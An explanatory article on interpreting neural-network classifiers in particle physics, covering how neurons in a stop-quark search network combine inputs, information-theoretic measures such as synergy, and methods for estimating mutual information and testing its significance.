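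Top pairs can also recoil against radiation, which gives their neutrinos extra momentum. To compare this effect in top and stop events, Roxlo and Reece split the simulated events by whether the most energetic jet appeared to come from a bottom quark. In events where it did not, the jet probably came from radiation. Those events had more missing momentum in both samples, but the increase was much larger for stops.

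### A neuron that uses every input

L5N10, in the fifth hidden layer, is one of the most important neurons in this network and separates signal from background about as well as the whole network does. All 19 inputs affect it, as their activation differences show:

| Inputs | Activation difference |
|---|---|
| Missing momentum | 0.50 |
| Angles of the two leptons | 0.30 and 0.27 |
| Momenta of the two jets | 0.24 and 0.23 |
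| Momenta of the two leptons | 0.20 and 0.19 |
| Pseudorapidities of the two jets | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| Pseudorapidities of the two leptons | 0.14 and 0.16 |
| Angles of the two jets | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Bottom-quark flags of the two jets | 0.06 and 0.12 |
| Four clockwise or anticlockwise signs | 0.07 to 0.12 |

Even the smallest value, 0.06, is three times the value for the sixth input to L2N12, the neuron that resembled m_T2. No short list of inputs describes L5N10 the way five inputs described L2N12.

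In the events that activation maximisation produces, the strongest pattern is still large missing momentum with leptons that point away from it. But the preference for those lepton directions is weaker than before, and it weakens further as the missing momentum grows. This is because recoil against a hard radiated jet pushes the leptons and the invisible particles the same way, so such events seldom have both leptons opposite the missing momentum. In the simulated events with at least 245 GeV of missing momentum, that arrangement is rarer for stops and rarer still for top quarks.

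Roxlo and Reece crudely imitated the network by adding the two lepton angles to the logarithm of the missing momentum. A threshold on such a sum acts as an "or" if either part can reach it with little contribution from the other. They conclude that the network requires either very high missing momentum or leptons that face away from it, and that events rarely have both. The sum reproduces the network's broad behaviour but separates signal from background less well than the network does, so the remaining inputs must also contribute.

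It is unclear what the inputs other than missing momentum contribute to neuron L5N10. The histograms that pair these inputs with missing momentum have complicated shapes, some of which Roxlo and Reece could not interpret physically. They built a substitute for the neuron from these histograms, called a caveman variable, which keeps some but not all of L5N10's ability to separate the classes.

### Does the network look for radiation?

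If the network accepts high missing momentum because radiation produces it, the events it selects should contain more radiation. Roxlo and Reece checked this with a rough estimate of the radiated jet's transverse momentum. When one of the two jets given to the network lacked a bottom-quark tag, they used that jet's momentum. When both jets had tags, they added the transverse momenta of the jets and leptons to the missing momentum, and took the size of the total as the momentum of whatever else was in the event.

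The most signal-like events had more energetic radiation by this estimate. But Roxlo and Reece judged that the network was mostly using missing momentum rather than selecting on radiation directly. The check supports their account but doesn't establish it. Radiation raises missing momentum, so a network that had learned only to prefer high missing momentum would also select events with more radiation. A stricter test would compare events with equal missing momentum and check whether the output still depends on the radiated jet. Conditional mutual information can measure this kind of dependence.

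### What a one-variable score misses

An analyst who tested an "or" neuron against one designed variable at a time would get a misleading picture, and two coins are enough to show why. Let A and B be independent fair coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the neuron be on if A or B (or both) is 1. It is on three quarters of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If A is 1, the neuron is certainly on and no uncertainty remains. If A is 0, the neuron copies B, and 1 bit remains. On average, knowing A leaves 0.5 bits, so

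I(neuron; A) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits

By symmetry, the neuron also shares 0.311 bits with B. A and B together determine it completely, so it shares 0.811 bits with the pair. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) gives the same values for a neuron that requires both A and B, because the calculation is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged.

Now suppose the neuron is on when exactly one of A and B is 1 ("exclusive or"). Whatever A is, the neuron is on half the time, so A alone gives no information about it. The same is true of B, but A and B together determine whether the neuron is on.

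| Neuron is on when | Bits shared with A | Bits shared with B | Bits shared with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B is 1 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| Exactly one of A and B is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With Roxlo and Reece's normalisation, the "or" neuron scores 0.35 against A, close to L2N12's 0.31 against m_T2. The two scores come from very different kinds of variable, so their similarity is no reason to think that L2N12 is an "or" neuron. But a score of this size can't, on its own, rule out an "or" neuron.

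Rare events make the problem worse. If A and B are independent and each is 1 on only a tenth of inputs, the normalised score of the "or" neuron against A rises to 0.49. An analyst might well name the neuron after A, even though A is 1 on only 53% of the inputs that turn the neuron on.

The "exactly one" neuron has the opposite problem, because an analyst who screened designed variables one by one with mutual information would discard both of the variables that determine it. Activation difference detects both. Replacing A with a random value flips the neuron half the time, and dividing that rate by the neuron's standard deviation of 0.5 gives an activation difference of 1, the same as for a neuron that copies A. An input can therefore have a large activation difference and no mutual information with the neuron, which suggests that the input matters only together with others.

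### Two toy networks

Roxlo and Reece's demonstration network had to solve a version of exclusive or. It decided whether the product of two numbers x and y was negative, which happens when exactly one of them is negative. The network had the same design as the physics networks, and they trained it on a million pairs.

The sums x + y and y − x, which the second-layer neurons L2N36 and L2N11 resembled, are useful because of an identity:

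4xy = (x + y)² − (y − x)²

The product is negative exactly when y − x has a larger absolute value than x + y, so later layers only have to compare those two absolute values. If the pairs (x, y) are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, x + y has exactly half a bit of mutual information with the sign of the product, while x alone has none.

Such sums help the network, but they are hard to recognize for an analyst whose designed variables are x and y. A neuron that computed x + y would share 0.72 bits with x and the same amount with y. An analyst who tested it only against x would see what looks like a noisy copy of x. The neuron's real meaning is simple, but the analyst would have to think of testing the sum to find it.

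The neurons in the second toy network have no such meaning. Roxlo and Reece trained it to decide from a pair of coordinates whether a point on a map of Hawaii lay on land. A coastline follows no formula, so the network had to memorise the map. Each of the neurons they examined responded to a slice or scoop of the map that was mostly land or mostly sea, and later layers combined these pieces into more complex shapes.

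Suppose that one such neuron is on for every point north-east of a diagonal across a square map. It has 0.28 bits of mutual information with latitude and the same amount with longitude, about as much as a neuron that agrees with an evenly split on/off variable on 80% of inputs. These matches are real, but "latitude" and "longitude" are poor labels because the neuron marks one side of an arbitrary line, which matters only because other neurons mark other lines. Roxlo and Reece suggest that the unreadable histograms of L5N10 may have the same explanation, with intermediate neurons learning parts of a larger pattern that make little sense separately. They add that studying many neurons at once might make the pattern clearer, but they did not attempt this.

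The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes polysemantic neurons from neurons with "mixed selectivity", which respond to combinations of variables. Mixed selectivity describes L5N10 better, because missing momentum and the lepton angles are parts of one physical situation rather than unrelated features.

### Synergy

Synergy is information that several variables provide together but none provides alone. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* treats exclusive or as the standard example, because all of its information is synergistic. The 2012 paper argues that the 1 bit provided by the pair of inputs must come entirely from their combination, because each input alone provides nothing.

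For the "or" neuron, researchers do not agree on the amount. The simplest method subtracts the two separate contributions from the joint one:

0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits

This difference can be negative when the two variables repeat each other's information. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) attribute the negative values to mixing up synergy with redundancy, the information that either variable could supply by itself. They propose partial information decomposition instead, which divides the joint information into four nonnegative parts: one unique to each variable, one redundant and one synergistic.

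Their method counts 0.311 bits as redundant and 0.5 bits as synergistic for a neuron that requires both A and B, as Timme and colleagues show. The 0.311 bits count as redundant because A and B provide equal amounts of information about each state of the neuron. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that independent coins have nothing in common and so cannot be redundant. On that view, 0.311 bits are unique to each coin and 0.189 are synergistic. The disagreement persists. Riedl and Rosas (2026) write in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible, so no single definition is best for every purpose.

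An analyst labeling a neuron can avoid most of this dispute, because the joint information is 0.811 bits under every definition. A alone provides only 0.311 bits, so "A" is an incomplete label.

### Stops that look like top quarks

The 185 GeV signal is a physical counterpart to the two-coin example. The stop is only slightly heavier than the top quark and neutralino combined, so the top quark carries away nearly all its energy and momentum. Physicists call such particles "stealth stops" because their events have little or no extra missing momentum (Han and Katz, 2013, *Stealth Stops and Spin Correlation*). Recoil adds little missing momentum, because a neutralino takes only about 3% of its stop's momentum, which is the ratio of their masses (5/185). *Revealing Compressed Stops Using High-Momentum Recoils* (2015) notes that this share falls to zero as the neutralino's mass does.

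Physicists already knew of two subtler differences between stop and top events. *(Light) Stop Signs* (2012), which Reece co-wrote, uses the fact that stops have no spin, so the two stops in a pair decay independently. The two top quarks in an ordinary pair have related spins, which link the directions of their decay products. Ordinary top quarks also tend to be further apart than stops in rapidity, a measure of motion along the beam that is closely related to pseudorapidity. Stop events should therefore be more common where the leptons are far apart in azimuthal angle but close in pseudorapidity.

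For this signal, Roxlo and Reece examined the final output instead of a hidden neuron. Its six most important inputs have activation differences between 0.44 and 0.55, so none of them dominates. The separation is also poor, since background outnumbers signal by nearly four to one even among the most signal-like events.

Activation maximisation again produced events with high missing momentum and leptons facing away from it. But the network also accepted leptons at smaller angles, provided the two angles were equal. This puzzled Roxlo and Reece at first, because they expected the leptons to be far apart, and two leptons at the same angle might be side by side. The sign inputs showed that, at the smaller angles, one lepton was clockwise from the missing momentum and the other anticlockwise, so they were on opposite sides of the detector.

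So the network had learned something more specific than a large separation between the leptons. Leptons at 90° on either side of the missing momentum are 180° apart, but so are leptons at 30° on one side and 150° on the other. The network favored the first arrangement, with the leptons roughly equally far from the missing momentum. Roxlo and Reece had not expected this from earlier work on spin, but they found in the simulated events that the signal does peak where both leptons are far from the missing momentum.

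The two signs behave like the two coins. Whether a lepton is clockwise or anticlockwise depends on which end of the beam one looks from, and the two beams are identical, so a test of either sign on its own would find nothing that helps separate stops from top quarks. The two signs together show whether the leptons are on the same side.

The network also used pseudorapidity unexpectedly. It favoured events in which the leading lepton had the lower pseudorapidity, whereas earlier work suggested that the two leptons' values should be close. The earlier work was right over all simulated events. But among events with more than 110 GeV of missing momentum and both leptons opposite to it, signal was relatively more common when the second lepton travelled much closer to the beam than the leading one and in the same direction along it. The meaning of one input therefore depends on the values of several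 others, and Roxlo and Reece suggest that the network again moves gradually between strategies.

Many of the artificial events had both leptons at about 90° to the missing momentum on the *same* side, a pattern that remained unexplained because the simulated events show no excess of signal there. Roxlo and Reece say the network may be using subtle correlations with inputs they had not identified.

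Alternatively, the cluster may have little to do with real collisions. Roxlo and Reece warn that gradient ascent, the step-by-step search behind activation maximisation, can leave the range of physically possible events. For example, a real lepton is either clockwise or anticlockwise, with a sign input of 1 or −1, but the search changes every input continuously and can end at values in between. Such values never appeared in training, so the network's response to them is not evidence about stops. Roxlo and Reece propose restricting the search to plausible events, perhaps with a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce realistic examples. They also found the lepton pattern in the simulated events, which makes it more credible than the unexplained cluster.

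### The cost of measuring pairs

Measuring pairs of inputs can catch some of what single-variable measurements miss, but the number of measurements grows quickly. Nineteen inputs form 171 pairs and 969 triplets. Testing all 284 hidden neurons against every pair takes 48,564 measurements instead of the 5,396 needed for single inputs, and some of the values will be high by chance.

Each measurement also needs more data as variables are added. With 20 bins for the neuron and 20 for each variable, a single variable requires a table of 400 cells, a pair 8,000 and a triplet 160,000. When events are scarce, chance differences between cells look like information. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, calculated that this error grows as S × R/N for one variable, S × R²/N for two and S × R³/N for three, where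 S is the number of bins for the target, R is the number for each variable and N is the number of samples.

The error mainly affects synergy. In three sets of brain recordings, Lorenz and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates of synergy exceeded corrected ones by about 60%, 200% and 800%. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* reports that a related measure can make three independent variables look highly synergistic when samples are few. An analyst searching for neurons that combine variables would therefore tend to find them even if none existed.

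Lorenz and colleagues' corrections worked well when N was larger than 4 × S × R². With 20 bins for each variable, that means more than 32,000 events for each pair. Most brain recordings have far fewer, but a particle simulation can easily produce that many. Roxlo and Reece had about 10 million simulated events for the 750 GeV signal alone, so they could have tested L5N10 against missing momentum and a lepton angle jointly.

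Analyzing pairs can also miss information. If a neuron is on when an odd number of three fair coins show heads, no two of the coins give any information about it, but all three together do. An analyst can't simply move on to larger groups, because the number of terms in a partial information decomposition grows too fast. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full calculation is impractical for six or more variables, and L5N10 has 19.

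## How mutual information is estimated, and how far the number can be trusted

Any mutual information score for a real network is an estimate from a finite number of events. The simplest method sorts the activations and the values of the designed variable into bins, and the result depends heavily on how many bins the analyst chooses. Other methods avoid bins but make different assumptions.

### Counting events in bins

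Dividing the activation into Bx bins and the designed variable into By bins gives a table with Bx × By cells. The fraction of events in each cell replaces p(x,y) in the formula for mutual information, and the row and column totals of these fractions replace p(x) and p(y).

We can check how binning affects a score by using two Gaussian variables, because their exact mutual information is known. For a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.20 bits. Binning can only discard information, so with unlimited data no choice of bins gives more than 1.20 bits. But each variable's entropy grows with the number of bins. With B equally full bins it is log₂ B, which is 3.32 bits for 10 bins and 6.64 bits for 100. The normalised score divides the mutual information by these entropies, so it is at most 1.20/3.32 = 0.36 with 10 bins and 1.20/6.64 = 0.18 with 100. With two bins the score is 0.41.

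Finer bins keep more of the information but give a lower normalised score, so two scores are comparable only if the analyst used the same bins for both. Roxlo and Reece found a score of 0.31 between a neuron and m_T2 but don't give their bins, which makes the score hard to interpret. If the variables were jointly Gaussian and the bins equally full, 0.31 would imply a correlation of at least 0.87 with 10 bins and at least 0.97 with 100.

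Bins also cause an error in the other direction, because chance differences between cells look like dependence. For N events, the upward bias is approximately

(Bx − 1)(By − 1) / (2N) nats

With 100 by 100 bins and 10,000 events, each cell holds one event on average, so many cells are empty and others contain three or four. The formula gives a bias of 0.49 nats. It slightly underestimates the bias when there are so few events per cell, and a direct calculation for unrelated variables gives about 0.56 nats, or 0.12 on the normalised scale. A neuron unrelated to the variable would therefore seem weakly matched to it.

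| Bins for each variable | Normalised score at correlation 0.9, unlimited data | Bias with 10,000 events (nats) | Bias with 10 million events (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.00005 | below 0.000001 |
| 10 | at most 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.000004 |
| 100 | at most 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.0005 |

This bias was almost certainly negligible for Roxlo and Reece, who had about 10 million events. It is also usually smaller for strongly related variables, because many combinations of values cannot occur and their cells in the table stay empty. Analysts can subtract an estimate of the bias, but Kraskov and colleagues warn that the first correction term is often not sufficient.

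### When the exact answer is infinite

Suppose a neuron's activation exactly equals a designed variable that can take any value between 0 and 1. With 10 equally full bins, the bin of one determines the bin of the other, so the binned mutual information is 3.32 bits. With 1,000 bins it is 9.97 bits. Each tenfold increase in the number of bins adds another 3.32 bits, and the exact mutual information is infinite because one value determines all of the other's infinitely many decimal places.

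The mutual information is also infinite if the activation is any smooth, non-constant function of the variable. Such a function must rise or fall somewhere, and over that stretch the activation follows the variable with unlimited precision. That stretch contributes an infinite amount of information, which flat stretches elsewhere do not cancel.

An estimate from bins is always finite, even when the true mutual information is infinite. With B equally full bins, it can never exceed log₂ B bits, however exact the relation. Adding noise also makes the mutual information finite, but the value then depends on the noise the analyst chose and gives no information about the neuron. For a Gaussian activation with a standard deviation of 1, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a mutual information of 2.31 nats between the original and noisy values. With noise of 0.01 it is 4.61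 nats, and with noise of 0.001 it is 6.91 nats.

Most comparisons between a neuron and a designed variable avoid the problem. The neuron that resembled m_T2 combines its five main inputs differently than m_T2 does, so events with the same m_T2 have a range of activations. The mutual information is then generally finite. Between a neuron and the network's entire input it is infinite, because the input determines the activation exactly.

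### The dispute over information planes

That comparison led to a dispute in 2018 and 2019. An information plane plots a layer's mutual information with the input on one axis and its mutual information with the correct class on the other. Each layer traces a curve during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made these plots popular with *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They used a small network with 4,096 equally likely inputs and sorted each neuron's activation into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. In their plots, information about the class rose quickly, and then information about the input fell slowly. They called this fall compression and linked it to the network's ability to handle new examples.

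*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) recounts that Saxe and colleagues (2018) saw no compression in networks of ReLU neurons and questioned the connection. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) then showed that the true mutual information could not have fallen in the original experiment. With activation functions that always increase, such as tanh, almost any set of weights gives different activations to different inputs, so a layer's mutual information with 4,096 equally likely inputs stays at ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves with smaller and smaller bins, they approached this constant.

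The estimate fell because activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together during training, so more of them landed in the same bin. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned estimate measured clustering. Geiger gives an example with 512 data points in four clusters, one for each class. The estimated information about the input is 2 bits if each cluster fits in its own bin, near zero if the bins are large enough to hold all four clusters, and about 9 bits if nearly every point has a bin to itself.

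Geiger also concludes that results from different estimators are not directly comparable, and that estimates can violate the data-processing inequality, so a later layer can appear to contain information that an earlier one lacked. Both conclusions matter for single neurons.

Rescaling a neuron's activations leaves the exact mutual information unchanged, but it can change the estimate. If the bins have a fixed width and the activations are multiplied by ten, they spread over more bins and the estimate usually changes. ReLU neurons make this worse because their activations have no upper limit, so there is no natural range to divide into bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes choosing the bins from the distribution of the activations, and finds that fixed bins consistently underestimate compression in a ReLU network. If each bin holds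 the same number of activations, the binning depends only on their order, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not change the estimate.

Goldfeld and colleagues offer another solution, which is to add Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. The mutual information is then finite and describes how the network actually works. On handwritten digits, networks without noise made 50 errors on average. Networks with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made 51, and those with 0.5 made about 2,200. The smaller amount of noise therefore barely affected accuracy, but the results describe a noisy network that few people would otherwise train.

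### Nearest neighbours instead of bins

Kraskov and colleagues' estimator, known as KSG from their initials, replaces the bins with a square box around each event. The analyst first rescales both variables to have equal spread. The method then finds each event's k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two events is the larger of their differences in x and in y. The distance to that neighbour is the half-width of the event's box.

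Next, the method counts the events whose x lies within that distance, whatever their y, and calls the number n_x. It does the same for y to find n_y. These events lie in a vertical and a horizontal strip that cross at the box. The estimate is

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1) ]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The formula compares the number of events in the box with the number expected if x and y were unrelated. With 1,000 events and k = 3, suppose each strip contains 50 events, a twentieth of the total. About one event in 400, or 2.5 events, should then fall where the strips cross. The box contains about that many, so the event contributes almost nothing to the estimate. If each strip contains 20 events instead, the expected number is only 0.4. Finding three neighbours in the box is then evidence of dependence,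 and the event contributes 1.79 nats.

The boxes are smaller where events are dense, so the resolution adapts to the data. Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimates for unrelated variables were zero to within statistical errors of about 0.001 to 0.0001 nats, but they could not prove that this always holds. They recommend a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes, because a smaller k makes the estimate noisier and a larger one blurs fine structure. For testing whether two variables are independent, they recommend a very large k, up to half the number of events.

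KSG assumes that events are spread evenly within each box, which fails when the relation is very tight. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) illustrates this with events along a narrow diagonal band, where a box is mostly empty space on either side of the band. KSG also failed on one distribution of very skewed variables, but gave excellent results on their logarithms, even though taking logarithms doesn't change the exact mutual information.

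Counting neighbours gives wrong answers when many events have identical values, because many events are then at the same distance. This is a particular problem for neurons, since an ordinary ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for many inputs. m_T2 is also exactly zero for many collisions. Kraskov and colleagues break the ties by adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰, and report satisfactory results.

### Training a network to estimate it

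Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train a second neural network to make the estimate. Their method, MINE, compares the real pairs (x, y) with unrelated pairs, in which x and y come from different events. For any function T that assigns a number to a pair,

I(X;Y) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln( average of e^T over unrelated pairs )

and the best possible T makes the two sides equal. MINE uses a neural network as T. It takes a batch of real pairs and shuffles the y values among them to make unrelated pairs. It then calculates the right-hand side and adjusts the network's weights to increase it. After many batches, the right-hand side is the estimate.

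The on/off neuron that agrees with an on/off variable 80% of the time has exactly 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats, of mutual information with it. Suppose T is 0.2 when the two agree and −0.2 when they disagree. The first average is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. Unrelated pairs agree half the time, so the second term is 0.02, and the bound is 0.10 nats. Training would move T towards ±0.69, where the bound reaches the exact value of 0.193 nats.

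A finite sample weakens the guarantee, because a flexible network can learn accidental patterns and overestimate the true value. Small batches also bias the training steps, which Belghazi and colleagues reduce with a moving average. In their tests with two one-dimensional Gaussian variables, both MINE and KSG nearly matched the exact answer. MINE did much better than KSG when each variable had 20 dimensions. A single neuron and a single designed variable have one dimension each, so an analyst who reads neurons one at a time gains little by using MINE instead of KSG.

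### Fitting a mixture of Gaussians

Piras and colleagues designed their estimator, GMM-MI, for interpreting neural networks. It describes the joint distribution as a weighted sum of two-dimensional bell curves, called a Gaussian mixture, and calculates the mutual information of the mixture. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a mixture with one component, starting from several random initial settings. Fit it to part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest.
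2. Add components one at a time until the prediction on the held-out data stops improving by more than a set threshold.
3. Draw new datasets from the original by sampling events with replacement (a procedure called bootstrapping), and fit a mixture with the chosen number of components to each.
4. Calculate the mutual information of each fitted mixture, using a large number of random points to approximate the integral.
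5. Report the mean and the standard deviation of the results.

The number of components serves a similar purpose to the number of bins, but this method chooses it from the data. The fifth step also gives an error bar, which neither KSG nor a simple binned estimate provides.

Piras and colleagues compared KSG, MINE and GMM-MI on only 200 samples from each of three types of distribution: a Gaussian and two skewed distributions, the gamma-exponential and the ordered Weinman exponential. Each has a known formula for its mutual information and a parameter that controls the strength of the dependence. KSG, with k = 1, was the fastest and came close to the true values over most of the range, but it was biased in some places, such as at Gaussian correlations near 0.4. MINE was slower, and its estimates varied considerably. GMM-MI agreed well with the true values and took about a second per estimate.

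They then tested GMM-MI alone on Gaussian data with a correlation of 0.6, where the exact mutual information is 0.223 nats. They repeated the estimate 500 times with 200, 2,000 and 20,000 samples. The average bias was always well below the typical error bar and shrank towards zero as the sample grew, and the error bars shrank in proportion to 1/√N. These results held when one variable was transformed with a cubic or logarithmic function. The untransformed test favours GMM-MI because a single component can fit Gaussian data exactly, so the transformed versions are more convincing. Unlike a ReLU neuron's activations, none of these distributions has a large share of identical values.

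Bootstrapping makes KSG estimates unreliable because resampling with replacement duplicates some events, and the duplicates affect the estimate as very fine structure would. On 200 Gaussian samples with a correlation of 0.6, bootstrapped KSG estimates were wrong by a factor of 4 on average. GMM-MI and MINE remained accurate, but MINE took about a hundred times as long.

### Shapes and dark matter halos

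Piras and colleagues applied GMM-MI to networks that compress data into a few numbers, called latent variables, rather than to classifiers. An encoder turns an image or a simulation into latent variables, and another part of the network uses them to reconstruct the image or predict some property. Training also pushes the latent variables to be independent of each other, which ordinary training does not do for a classifier's hidden neurons.

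The first network compressed computer-generated pictures of simple objects into six latent variables. Six factors determine each picture: the object's shape, size and orientation, and the colours of the floor, wall and object. The 480,000 pictures cover every combination once, and Piras and colleagues estimated the mutual information from a tenth of them. Four of the latent variables each carried information about a single factor, while the other two mixed size with shape. Those two shared 0.04 ± 0.01 nats with each other, as much as two Gaussian variables with a correlation of about 0.28. Every other pair of latent variables shared less than 0.0001 nats.

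The second network compressed simulated dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter in which galaxies form. It used three latent variables to predict a halo's density at 13 distances from its centre. GMM-MI used 4,332 halos to estimate the mutual information between each latent variable and the density at each distance. For one latent variable and the innermost distance, the estimate was 0.026 ± 0.003 nats with seven mixture components and 0.025 ± 0.003 nats with four, so the number of components hardly affected the result in this case.

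An earlier analysis of the same halos had used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each data point and adds them up. No single bump width was right for all of the comparisons. The GMM-MI estimates were closer to those from narrow bumps where mutual information was high, and Piras and colleagues conclude that the wide bumps had blurred real structure. Where mutual information was low, the GMM-MI estimates were closer to those from wide bumps, because the narrow ones had followed chance variations in the sample.

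Piras and colleagues also examined a network that compresses the spectra of stars. They suspected that an earlier analysis of that network had overestimated the mutual information by using histograms with 40 bins. The bias formula supports this suspicion. If the analysis used all of the roughly 7,000 spectra, a table of 40 by 40 bins would have an upward bias of about 0.11 nats, four times the value just given for the halos.

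### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared KSG, MINE and several other estimators on data whose mutual information was known and found "no universal winner". When x and y each had one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than MINE and related estimators and needed less computation. Estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data, handled strong dependence better but tended to overestimate mutual information when there were few samples. The comparison did not include GMM-MI.

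KSG's average error on Gaussian data in this benchmark was large, at 1.80 nats with k = 1 and 2.85 with k = 20, but the true values ranged from 0 to 10 nats. Errors averaged over that range are a poor guide to the error for a neuron that shares half a nat with a designed variable. An analyst is unlikely to see values near the top of the range. For a single pair of Gaussian variables, 10 nats requires a correlation that differs from 1 by about one part in a billion. The emphasis on strong dependence probably also explains why k = 1 worked best, when Kraskov and colleagues had recommended 2 to 4.

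*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tests neural estimators on Gaussian data, images of digits and numerical representations of film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits. Its proposed estimator comes closest to the true values. This result is useful for measuring the information in a whole layer, but even the lowest value tested is higher than the 1.20 bits shared by two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9.

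For one neuron and one continuous variable, KSG or GMM-MI seems a better choice than a neural estimator. With millions of events, bins that each hold the same number of events are also reasonable, provided the analyst reports the number of bins. KSG and GMM-MI give raw mutual information, which an analyst cannot normalise by the square root of the entropies because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units and can be negative. One alternative is to convert the mutual information to an equivalent Gaussian correlation.

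### Shuffling, and the cost of searching

An estimate above zero may still be due to chance. To check, an analyst can shuffle the designed variable among the events, which breaks any relation with the neuron but leaves both sets of values unchanged, and then recompute the mutual information with the same estimator and settings. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times gives the range of estimates to expect from unrelated variables, including any bias from the bins. If the real estimate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, a neuron unrelated to the variable would rarely produce an estimate that high.

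The error bar from GMM-MI cannot replace this test, because the mutual information of a fitted mixture is never negative and will usually be slightly positive even for unrelated variables.

A search over many neurons needs a stricter standard than the 95% test. Suppose an analyst compares the 284 neurons in Roxlo and Reece's network with ten designed variables. This gives 2,840 estimates, and about 142 would pass the test by chance if no neuron were related to any variable.

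To correct for this, the analyst shuffles the ten designed variables as a set, so that each event receives all ten values from another event, and keeps each event's 284 neuron activations together. This breaks the link between the neurons and the variables but preserves the correlations within each group. After each shuffle, the analyst recomputes all 2,840 estimates and records the highest. A match in the unshuffled data counts as significant if its estimate exceeds 95% of these maxima. All the estimates should use the same number of equally full bins, because a variable with more bins has a larger bias and would otherwise produce most of the maxima.

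With 1,000 events and 10 by 10 bins, unrelated variables give 0.041 nats on average. A single comparison would need about 0.052 nats to pass, and the best of 2,840 independent comparisons would need about 0.072. Correcting for the number of comparisons matters for matches between these two thresholds. Roxlo and Reece's 0.31 corresponds to at least 0.7 nats if they used ten or more equally full bins, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

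With large samples, the shuffling test becomes too easy to pass. With 10 million events, the threshold for the best of 2,840 comparisons falls to about 0.000007 nats, equivalent to a correlation of 0.004. Even a neuron with random weights would probably exceed this threshold when compared with m_T2. A stricter test replaces the shuffled data with untrained copies of the network and takes the highest score in each copy.

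Training makes neurons respond differently to signal and background, so they will share information with any variable that also differs between the two. A stricter control is to shuffle m_T2 separately within each class, which preserves the difference between the classes. A neuron that only separates signal from background would then have about the same mutual information with the shuffled m_T2 as with the real one, while a neuron that follows m_T2 within each class would have more with the real one.

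## A quark and gluon jet classifier whose designed variables are correlated

An accurate score can still suggest the wrong label for a neuron, because the variables that physicists design are often correlated. Jets with many particles also tend to be wide, so a neuron that follows one of these properties will seem to follow the other. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn faced this problem in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025, revised 2026). They examined a network that separates jets started by quarks from those started by gluons, and compared directions in one of its layers with particle count, width and many other variables.

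### Why gluon jets contain more particles

Quarks and gluons carry colour charge, the strong force's equivalent of electric charge. A fast quark or gluon emits gluons, which emit more gluons or split into quarks, until the shower turns into the particles that a detector records. The amount each emits is roughly proportional to its colour factor, which is 4/3 for a quark and 3 for a gluon, so a gluon emits about 9/4 times as much as a quark of the same energy. The extra radiation gives gluon jets more particles on average, spreads them over a wider angle and divides the momentum more evenly among them. These properties are correlated partly because they all depend on the amount of radiation.

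Vent and colleagues simulated their jets with Pythia, a standard program for generating collisions. Each collision produced one jet and a Z boson that decayed to undetected neutrinos. They labelled each jet "quark" or "gluon" according to the process they had set Pythia to simulate. These labels are partly a convention, because the distinction is exactly defined only in the simplest approximation. Beyond it, a quark can pass most of its momentum to a gluon it emits. The sample contained 600,000 jets, half of each kind, and they used 400,000 for training.

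### From particles to 64 outputs

The network, ParticleNet-Lite, is a compact version of a widely used jet classifier. It receives the direction, momentum, energy and type of up to 100 particles per jet. For each particle, it finds the nearest neighbours and passes the particle's features and its differences from each neighbour through a small trainable function. It combines the results into 64 numbers per particle, then averages each of these numbers over all the particles in the jet (average pooling). Its final layers turn the 64 averages into the probability that a quark started the jet.

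The network can recover the number of particles even after averaging over them, because its inputs include the logarithm of each particle's share of the jet's transverse momentum. The shares add up to about 1, so their average over n particles is about 1/n.

### Principal components

Vent and colleagues did not compare the 64 pooled outputs with physics variables one at a time. They first compressed them with principal component analysis, on the grounds that the classifier might not need all 64. The analysis subtracts each output's mean and calculates the covariance matrix

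Σ = XᵀX / (N − 1)

where X has one row for each of the N jets and one column for each output. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the jets along its direction. The first component is a jet's position along the direction with the largest variance. The second is its position along the direction with the largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Over the whole sample, the components are uncorrelated with each other.

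For example, suppose two outputs a and b each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The first principal component is (a + b)/√2, with variance 1.8, and the second is (a − b)/√2, with variance 0.2. Most of the variation between jets is in the sum, which neither output isolates.

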